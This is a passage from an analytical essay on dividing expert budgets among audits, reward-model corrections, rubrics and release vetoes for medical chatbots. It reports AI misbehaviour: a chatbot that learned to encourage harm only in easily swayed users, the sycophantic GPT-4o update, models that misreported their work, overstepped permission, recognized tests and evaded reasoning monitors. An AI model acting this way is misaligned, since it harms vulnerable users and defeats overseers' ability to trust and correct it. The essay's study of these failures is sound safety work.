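Williams and colleagues tested the effect only on simulated users, who were more easily pleased by harmful replies than most people would be. The booking tool that never works is also unrealistic. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators about factual and programming questions.

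Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models in their 2026 experiments on rubric graders. Their results also suggest that a better veto model would help, since their weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, the model Williams's team used for its vetoes. But even their strong grader missed some failures, which training could then reinforce.

### When only a few users are easily swayed

In the main experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues also tested the therapy chatbot on a more realistic mixture, in which as few as 2% of users did. The chatbot had notes on each user, and these described those who did as gullible or dependent on its advice. After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

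The model could tell the two kinds of user apart even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In another run, the notes differed only in saying that the easily swayed users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to rely on that. In a further run, both kinds of user started with identical messages, and the model had to tell them apart as they talked. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with the easily swayed users and 20% with the others.

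This makes a release veto much harder to use well. Expert testers who play 100 randomly chosen users have a 13% chance of missing the 2% entirely. If only one conversation in 100 is about a personal problem of this kind, the harmful behaviour appears in one random conversation in 5,000, and an audit of 300 answers would probably find none. Standard public tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language did not reveal the problem either, because the model trained with 2% of such users scored the same as the original.

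Adding general safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data, but it improved the scores on the public tests. A developer who based a release veto on those scores would have been more willing to release the model.

Experts could test for this behaviour directly by giving the chatbot the same message twice with different notes about the user. At $25 per judgement, 100 pairs would cost $5,000. But the experts would have to guess which differences matter, and they would probably not think to vary the user's favourite colour.

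One advantage of expert judgements is that the policy normally has no information about the expert who will review an answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most experts share. Users, by contrast, reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, which lets the policy adapt to each user's weaknesses.

### The GPT-4o update: a veto that OpenAI did not use

In April 2025, training on user ratings went wrong in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, passed nearly every check before the company had to withdraw it.

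The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. But the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had helped cause the problem. If users tend to reward flattery, they will do so in a trial as well as in training, so the trial was a poor check for flattery.

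OpenAI also had staff talk to the model, and some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. These testers were experienced model designers, not practitioners such as psychiatrists. Some were more worried about the model's tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, and avoiding it was part of its published guidelines for model behaviour, but no test in the release process measured it. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but mainly to track progress.

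The company therefore had to decide whether to follow good numbers or its testers' vague objection. It followed the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. Delaying the update for another week of testing would have done little harm in comparison.

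In that first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change may help when users come to regret advice they first liked, but it does not help when they never learn the advice was wrong.

In the second account, OpenAI made a stronger promise to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws, as reasons to stop a launch. It committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when user trials looked good.

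### What has come of the promise?

In October 2025, OpenAI described new tests that address some of these concerns. They cover emotional reliance on the chatbot and conversations with people who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The company built the tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the error rates are not typical of ordinary traffic. Tests like these make it easier to block a launch because nobody has to rely on a feeling to justify it, but they cover only problems that someone has already noticed.

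In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This veto concerned what people or the model itself might do with a dangerous skill, and had little to do with pleasing users. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before the company's own staff can use it, so the veto applies well before release.

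The clearest case came on September 28, 2026, when OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, it had become less honest about what it had and had not done, and more likely to press ahead without permission or use outside tools when this might be unsafe.

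In this case, OpenAI kept its promise to treat deception as a reason to stop a launch. In 2025, deception tests had mostly served to track progress. The case does not show whether OpenAI would keep the other half of its promise, which was to block a model that had good test results if its testers were uneasy. OpenAI faced that choice with GPT-4o but not with GPT-6.1 Astra, which did poorly on the tests themselves.

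In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out a more formal process, which requires one safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. OpenAI's advisory group may review these decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, so the company still decides whether to veto its own products.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. OpenAI's safety report on the release, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), found that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This fault resembles that of the booking chatbot that did not report a failed booking, and it is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It may have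 been milder in the released model. Still, a promise to block launches over deception means little unless it states how much deception is acceptable.

### Passing the test by luck or by recognizing it

Release vetoes also have a selection effect. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing the safety tests by luck. If a developer produces five unsafe versions and releases the first that passes, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. Versions of a real model resemble one another, so the real chance would usually be lower. But a developer that adjusts a model until it passes should confirm the result with tests it didn't use when making the adjustments.

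A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. The system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings make a passed safety test less reassuring, though they don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves worse with real users. Mowshowitz expects test results to become more misleading over time, so he takes an unchanged score as a sign that safety is getting worse.

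### What vetoes cost when they are wrong

Vetoes can make a chatbot less useful. Even without a hard veto, Meta's chatbot refused about 15% of acceptable requests before the team gave hearts any weight. A veto can also lead an AI agent, which carries out tasks for users, to leave a job unfinished. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, but OpenAI held it back partly because it overstepped its authority.

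A developer can relax the screen to reduce refusals, but harmful requests may then get through more easily. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models had become easier to trick into answering, and then adjusted their refusals of high-risk requests.

Release vetoes also cause delay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra nearly two months after deciding to scrap it. Users waited two to seven weeks past the planned October launch for an improved model. A delay can do harm if the older model gives worse medical advice than the new one would have, so the developer should compare the new model's dangerous answers with those of the model people would keep using, as well as with a fixed standard.

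How many experts must object before a veto applies matters a great deal. Suppose that each expert misses 20% of harmful answers, wrongly objects to 5% of acceptable ones, and makes mistakes independently of the others:

| Rule | Harmful answers missed | Acceptable answers blocked | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert decides | 20% | 5% | $25 |
| Any one of three can block | 0.8% | 14.3% | $75 |
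| Two of three must agree to block | 10.4% | 0.7% | $75 |

Letting any single expert veto an answer makes sense when the answer could kill someone, but it would work badly as a general filter because it would remove one acceptable answer in seven. A majority rule blocks very few acceptable answers but misses thirteen times as many harmful ones as the single-expert veto. The testers' unease about GPT-4o would have stopped the launch under a single-expert veto, but perhaps not under a majority rule.

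None of these rules corrects a bias that the experts share. The physicians who marked answers down when they knew an AI had written them would probably also veto too many answers. Reviewers of a chatbot's answers know that an AI wrote them, but a developer can at least hide which answers were flagged by mixing in some unflagged ones, as in an audit.

Excessive vetoes are also hard to notice. A harmful answer that experts let through may hurt a user or prompt a complaint, but no user sees or rates a good answer that they block, so the satisfaction data don't show the loss. The developer can measure it by having other experts review a random sample of blocked answers. At $25 each, 200 reviews would cost $5,000, about 1% of the cost of having experts check the flags in the earlier example.

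## How should a limited expert budget be divided?

Each of the four designs misses some failures, so a developer will usually need more than one. OpenAI combined designs in its mental health programme of October 2025. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal responses, rated and analysed the chatbot's responses, and gave general guidance.

OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses in sensitive conversations, which it calls taxonomies, and used them to train the model and measure how well it behaved. Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 responses. At $25 per response, this would cost about $45,000.

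The reviewers worked on serious mental health situations rather than a random sample of traffic. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts. On average, a random sample of 4,000 messages would include two with signs of suicidal thoughts and fewer than one with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

### Clinicians' results and automated scores

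The clinicians and the automated tests both found that the new version of GPT-5 was better, but by very different amounts:

| Area | Clinicians: fall in undesired responses | Automated tests: share of responses that complied | Automated tests: fall in responses that did not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% → 92% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% → 91% | 61% |
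| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | 50% → 97% | 94% |

The last column shows the automated scores in the same form as the clinicians' results. For example, a rise in compliance from 27% to 92% means failures fell from 73% to 8%.

Even so, the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. If the August version did worse than GPT-4o on these conversations, the automated tests would show a larger improvement than the clinicians' ratings, even if clinicians and AI graders agreed about every response.

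OpenAI had built the tests around its existing models' failures, so the August model was likely to score poorly, and almost any change to it might have raised its score a little. AI graders did the scoring, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

To find out whether the AI graders are too generous, a developer should have clinicians and the graders judge the same responses from the same two versions. With 200 responses from each version, this would cost $10,000.

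### A safety feature that users did not notice

Users' ratings would not have revealed the value of a feature OpenAI described in May 2026. The company trained a model to write short notes about earlier signs of danger for ChatGPT to consider in later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the wider update improved safe responses across several conversations by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes.

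This should reassure a developer who worries that safety will reduce user satisfaction. But a developer who chose features by user preference alone would have had no reason to keep this one. The result comes from internal testing, and OpenAI does not give the number of users, so users may still have a small preference either way.

OpenAI later used lay people's views only where they were likely to be informative. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a public test developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that two specialists independently wrote criteria for each of the 1,215 conversations, and a third reviewed them. OpenAI also consulted 44 adults who had used AI for emotional or mental health support, but only about non-acute conversations. It concluded that their views complement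 clinical guidance but cannot replace it.

### What $100,000 buys

Suppose the developer of a medical assistant has $100,000 for experts and already receives user ratings for free. AI grading comes out of a separate budget. The money would buy any one of the following:

- 4,000 expert judgements
- about 1,330 rubrics at $75 each
- review of about 19% of the 20,880 flags in the veto example, which would find about 170 of the 1,000 harmful answers

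These amounts are small by the standards of the largest companies. The budget would pay for about a quarter as many rubrics as HealthBench has. Over two years, physicians reviewed more than 600,000 outputs from ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's medical product, according to *260 врачей из 60 стран проверили 600 тысяч ответов ChatGPT Health* (2026). At $25 each, those reviews would have cost $15 million.

The table compares the four designs at the illustrative prices. "Catches" means that a design reveals most of a problem, "reduces" means that it removes part of the problem, and "misses" means that it does little about the problem.

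| | Spot-check audit | Corrected reward model | Expert rubrics | Safety veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off cost | $6,000 for guidelines and training | $25,000 for 1,000 labels | $75 per question, plus $5,000 to check the grader | $15,000 to tune a screen on 600 flagged answers |
| Cost per item | $25 | Almost nothing | About $0.02 | $0.05 or less, or $25 if an expert reviews it |
| Scattered error | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Misses |
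| Shared bias | Catches | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces, for serious harm |
| Rare harm | Misses, unless targeted | Misses | Reduces, if a criterion covers it | Reduces |
| Changes in the policy's behaviour | Catches, if repeated | Misses, until relabelled | Misses | Misses |
| Experts' own errors | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

The audit has the best record in the table, but it only measures problems. The other designs change what the chatbot learns or what users see, and they need an audit to show whether the change helped. None of the four designs accounts for experts' errors, because they all treat expert judgement as correct.

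### Has anyone compared the designs at equal cost?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare all four designs at equal cost. The closest work compares kinds of labels and gives some guidance on using a small number of expensive ones.

In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues trained three small language models on human and AI-generated preference data separately, spending the same amount on each type. Human examples cost $1.30 each and AI-generated ones one to two cents, so $1,000 bought 769 human examples or, for the helpfulness task, about 98,000 AI-generated ones. The AI-generated data did at least as well at every matched budget. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat the best result from AI-generated data on helpfulness, but none did on summarization.

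Banerjee and colleagues spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data, and the mixtures almost always did worse than the better of the two sources alone. They used crowd prices, and an AI judge decided which answers were better, so the experiment provides little evidence about medical accuracy. It does suggest that developers should not simply mix expert labels into a much larger pool of cheap ones. Labels used to correct the reward model or test the result can have a disproportionately large effect.

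Training on a small amount of human data can make a model worse. One model's success rate at summarization fell from 41% to 20% after Banerjee and colleagues trained it on 230 human examples. It recovered only when they used about 6,000. At $25 each, 6,000 expert examples would cost $150,000, more than the whole budget.

Cheap AI labels also did well for detecting hate speech. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, $29 of AI labels produced a better classifier than $44 of carefully chosen human labels in three of four settings, and a similar one in the fourth. However, recognizing hate speech takes less specialist knowledge than checking a drug dose.

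*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using the same experts' time. Fifty-one lawyers assessed AI-written legal documents of three intended levels of quality. On some tasks they scored documents against an existing rubric, and on others they chose the better of two. A rubric score took a median of 4.7 minutes (about $12 at $150 an hour), and a comparison took 1.9 minutes (about $5). The comparisons favoured the document of higher intended quality 67% of the time, and the rubric scores did so 54% of the time.

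Comparisons may be worse value than they seem here, because the better documents were usually longer. When the researchers reversed which document was longer, they estimated that about two thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. The remaining third would give a success rate of about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%. Favouring length is not always a bias, since a thorough legal analysis may need more words. But a reward model trained on these comparisons could lead an AI to write at length, as happened with the medical model trained on rubrics. The study did not train any models, so it doesn't show which kind of judgement is better for training.

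Other researchers have treated the budget as a mathematical problem. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) describes a choice between a cheap preference and a more expensive package that also includes the true answer. If a preference costs 1 and the package costs *ρ*, then

*ρ* × (number of packages) + (number of preferences alone) ≤ budget

*ρ* is 51 at the illustrative prices when a lay rating serves as the preference and an expert judgement as the true answer. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025) describes a method for choosing which expert should answer each question when experts charge different amounts. A developer could apply the same idea by paying a general practitioner for routine answers and a cardiologist only for difficult ones.

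### Two ways to divide the money

The right way to divide an expert budget depends mostly on how much harm a bad answer can do. A bad answer would probably do less harm in a service that explains medical terms and gives general advice about sleep, exercise and colds than in one that answers questions about drug doses, drug interactions and chest pain.

| Use of expert time | Low-stakes service | High-stakes service |
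|---|---|---|
| Audits of answers given to users | $40,000: four audits of 400 answers | $25,000: 1,000 unflagged answers, 900 of them on risky topics |
| Labels to correct the reward model | $25,000: 1,000 comparisons | None |
| Rubrics | $15,000: 200 rubrics | $30,000: 300 rubrics, each checked by a second expert |
| Checking the AI grader | $5,000: two experts judge 100 answers | $5,000: two experts judge 100 answers |
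| Tests before release | None | $15,000: 600 answers to hard questions |
| Checking the automatic screen | $5,000: 200 blocked answers | $15,000: 600 flagged answers |
| Reserve | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The low-stakes split assumes that most mistakes waste a user's time rather than cause injury, that users can judge much of what they want from an answer, and that the same questions come up often. Its main risk is a common, mild bias, such as a preference for confident advice. If 5% of answers contain a particular error, an audit of 400 answers will include about 20 with that error. Each audit estimates expert approval with a standard error of about two percentage points, so comparing consecutive quarters should reveal a fall of about eight points.

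An audit may need fewer labels if it concentrates on informative cases. In *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026), a method for choosing which chatbot comparisons to label needed 37% to 48% fewer labels than random choice to reach the same precision. But annotators in that test labelled 30% to 50% of the data, whereas 400 answers are a tiny share of a chatbot's traffic, so the developer should not count on the same reduction.

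The 1,000 comparisons are fewer than the 1,700 in the smallest budget Driss and colleagues tested, so this part of the plan is risky. Buying them after the first audit would be sensible, because the developer will then know whether users and experts disagree enough to justify them. Buying more lay ratings instead probably wouldn't help. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million unfiltered preference pairs to their data, the reward model hardly improved.

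The 200 rubrics should cover specific questions that users ask often. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of general criteria did worse in training than rubrics written for each question, because the general list missed the errors common to each question.

### When a rare error can kill

The high-stakes split spends more on known dangers and less on average answers. It assumes that 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful, that the developer knows which topics are riskiest, and that an automatic screen catches 90% of harmful answers, as in the veto example. It also assumes that user ratings affect only tone, while rubrics guide the medical content, so the developer does not need to correct users' judgements of accuracy.

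Sampling by risk matters because an ordinary collection of medical questions may contain few dangerous ones. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) examined 332 mental health conversations in HealthBench. About 27% concerned postpartum depression, but only 4.5% (about 15 conversations) concerned a suicidal crisis and 0.9% (about 3) concerned psychosis.

A second expert spends ten minutes checking each rubric for missing criteria and weak penalties, which raises the price per rubric from $75 to $100. The release test uses 300 hard questions, with one answer to each from the current version and one from the proposed version. If the share of unacceptable answers rose from 20% to 30%, the test would detect the change about four times in five.

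Reviewing 600 flagged answers would turn up about 26 harmful ones and 574 false alarms. Both are useful for improving the screen.

The budget is still too small to establish that the service is safe. In the veto example, 100 harmful answers in a million passed the screen. Suppose that 90 of these were among 50,000 unflagged answers on risky topics. The 900 checks on those topics would find one or two of them on average, with a 20% chance of finding none. Finding none would rule out only rates above about 1 in 300, or about 167 harmful answers in that group.

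Having experts review every flag costs $580 per harmful answer found, which is poor value if a harmful answer usually wastes an afternoon of someone's time. If 1 harmful answer in 1,000 would kill someone, finding each potentially fatal answer costs $580,000, which many people would think worth paying. A developer with only $100,000 should instead have the assistant refer the most dangerous questions to a pharmacist or doctor. This makes the assistant somewhat less useful but requires no expert judgements.

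Both splits depend heavily on experts' hourly rates. At $500 an hour, the top rate *Metric Match* cites for cancer specialists, the whole budget would buy only 1,200 ten-minute judgements. Checking an AI grader can also become expensive. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) required about 500 hours of skilled annotation, which comes to $24,500 at $49 an hour and would have been $75,000 at $150 an hour. The $5,000 in these plans pays for a much narrower check, which should concentrate on the criteria with the most points.

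### Designs that share a blind spot

Combining two designs adds little protection if both depend on the same list of known problems. OpenAI used its taxonomies both to train the model and to define what its automated tests measured. If a taxonomy omits a kind of harm, training will not discourage it, the tests will not detect it, and a screen that uses the taxonomy will not block it.

The same risk arises when one group of doctors writes the rubrics, labels the comparisons and sets the veto rules. Using the same AI model to grade answers in training and to screen them afterwards creates a similar overlap.

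Other experts using a different method can fill some of the gaps. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, published an independent test of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. More than 30 clinical experts helped define 14 behaviours to look for. Half had well-understood effects on people in crisis, and the rest were less clear-cut behaviours that the team identified during the evaluation.

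The independent results support OpenAI's broad claim of progress. The newest models from several companies reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. But recent models would still help with creative writing even when details suggested the story was about the user's own suicide. A guide written mainly for explicit crises could easily fail to cover such requests.

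Transluce also relied on AI judges, so its test may share some blind spots with the companies' own tests, though it checked the judges against human labels. A developer with a small budget can get part of the benefit by having at least one expert read complete answers without a rubric. In the high-stakes plan, the experts who audit live answers should not have written the rubrics.

### Labels to keep out of training

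A developer that trains its reward model on every expert label it has paid for has none left to test how well the model will judge new answers. The model's agreement with the labels it was trained on can't show this, because it may have learned the experts' general standards or only their verdicts on the questions they labeled.

Choosing the best-scoring version also inflates its result, much as repeated attempts can get an unsafe model past a release veto. Suppose ten versions of a chatbot all have a true approval rate of 80%, and experts audit 400 answers from each. The standard error is then two points, so the best-scoring version will score about 83% through luck alone. The developer needs a fresh audit of the chosen version to get an unbiased estimate.

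The developer should therefore hold out some labels, using them neither for training nor for choosing between versions. Yang and colleagues recommend separating data by task. In medicine, this would mean keeping every answer to a held-out question out of training. If one answer to a question about warfarin and ibuprofen were in the training data and another in the test, the model could learn the test answer during training. The rubric for a held-out question should stay out of training for the same reason.

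In the low-stakes plan, the developer at first keeps the 1,600 audit judgements out of training. After each audit, it can move most of that audit's labels into training, because the next audit will use new answers. It should keep some questions permanently out of training so that it can compare versions over time. In the high-stakes plan, the developer should keep the 600 release-test judgements out of training for as long as the test is in use.

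### When to pay for another review

A new model version is the clearest reason to consult the experts again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) appeared 16 days after the company announced its mental health improvements. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3% on the automated mental health test, down from 94.4% for the October model it replaced, and 94.5% on the emotional reliance test, down from 98.6%. The failure rate doubled on the first test and nearly quadrupled on the second, though OpenAI described both falls in score as slight.

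Early, low-confidence measurements on live users indicated a small improvement in mental health responses. When two measures conflict on a dangerous topic, experts should read a sample of the answers before the developer decides which measure to trust.

The same document shows why a change in the test or its grader should also prompt a check. The August version of GPT-5 scored 50.7% for emotional reliance in October's report but 68.8% in November's. OpenAI had warned that its measurements might not stay comparable as its tools changed, and it rescored the old models alongside the new one. Comparing GPT-5.1's November score with the October figures would have mixed changes in the test with changes in the model.

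New users and new uses also matter when dividing the budget. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* reports an outside study in which ChatGPT Health understated the urgency of more than half of the scenarios that physicians considered emergencies. Its crisis alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk cases but not in some higher-risk ones. OpenAI's very large programme of physician review did not prevent these failures, and the researchers called for continued independent testing as models change.

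The developer should also ask for a review when medical guidance changes, when a serious complaint arrives, or when satisfaction rises but the expert-based scores do not improve. The $10,000 reserve in each plan would pay for 400 judgements, enough for one full audit or four quick checks of 100 answers. The developer should set the conditions for using the reserve before a launch, when nobody yet has a favourable satisfaction score to defend.
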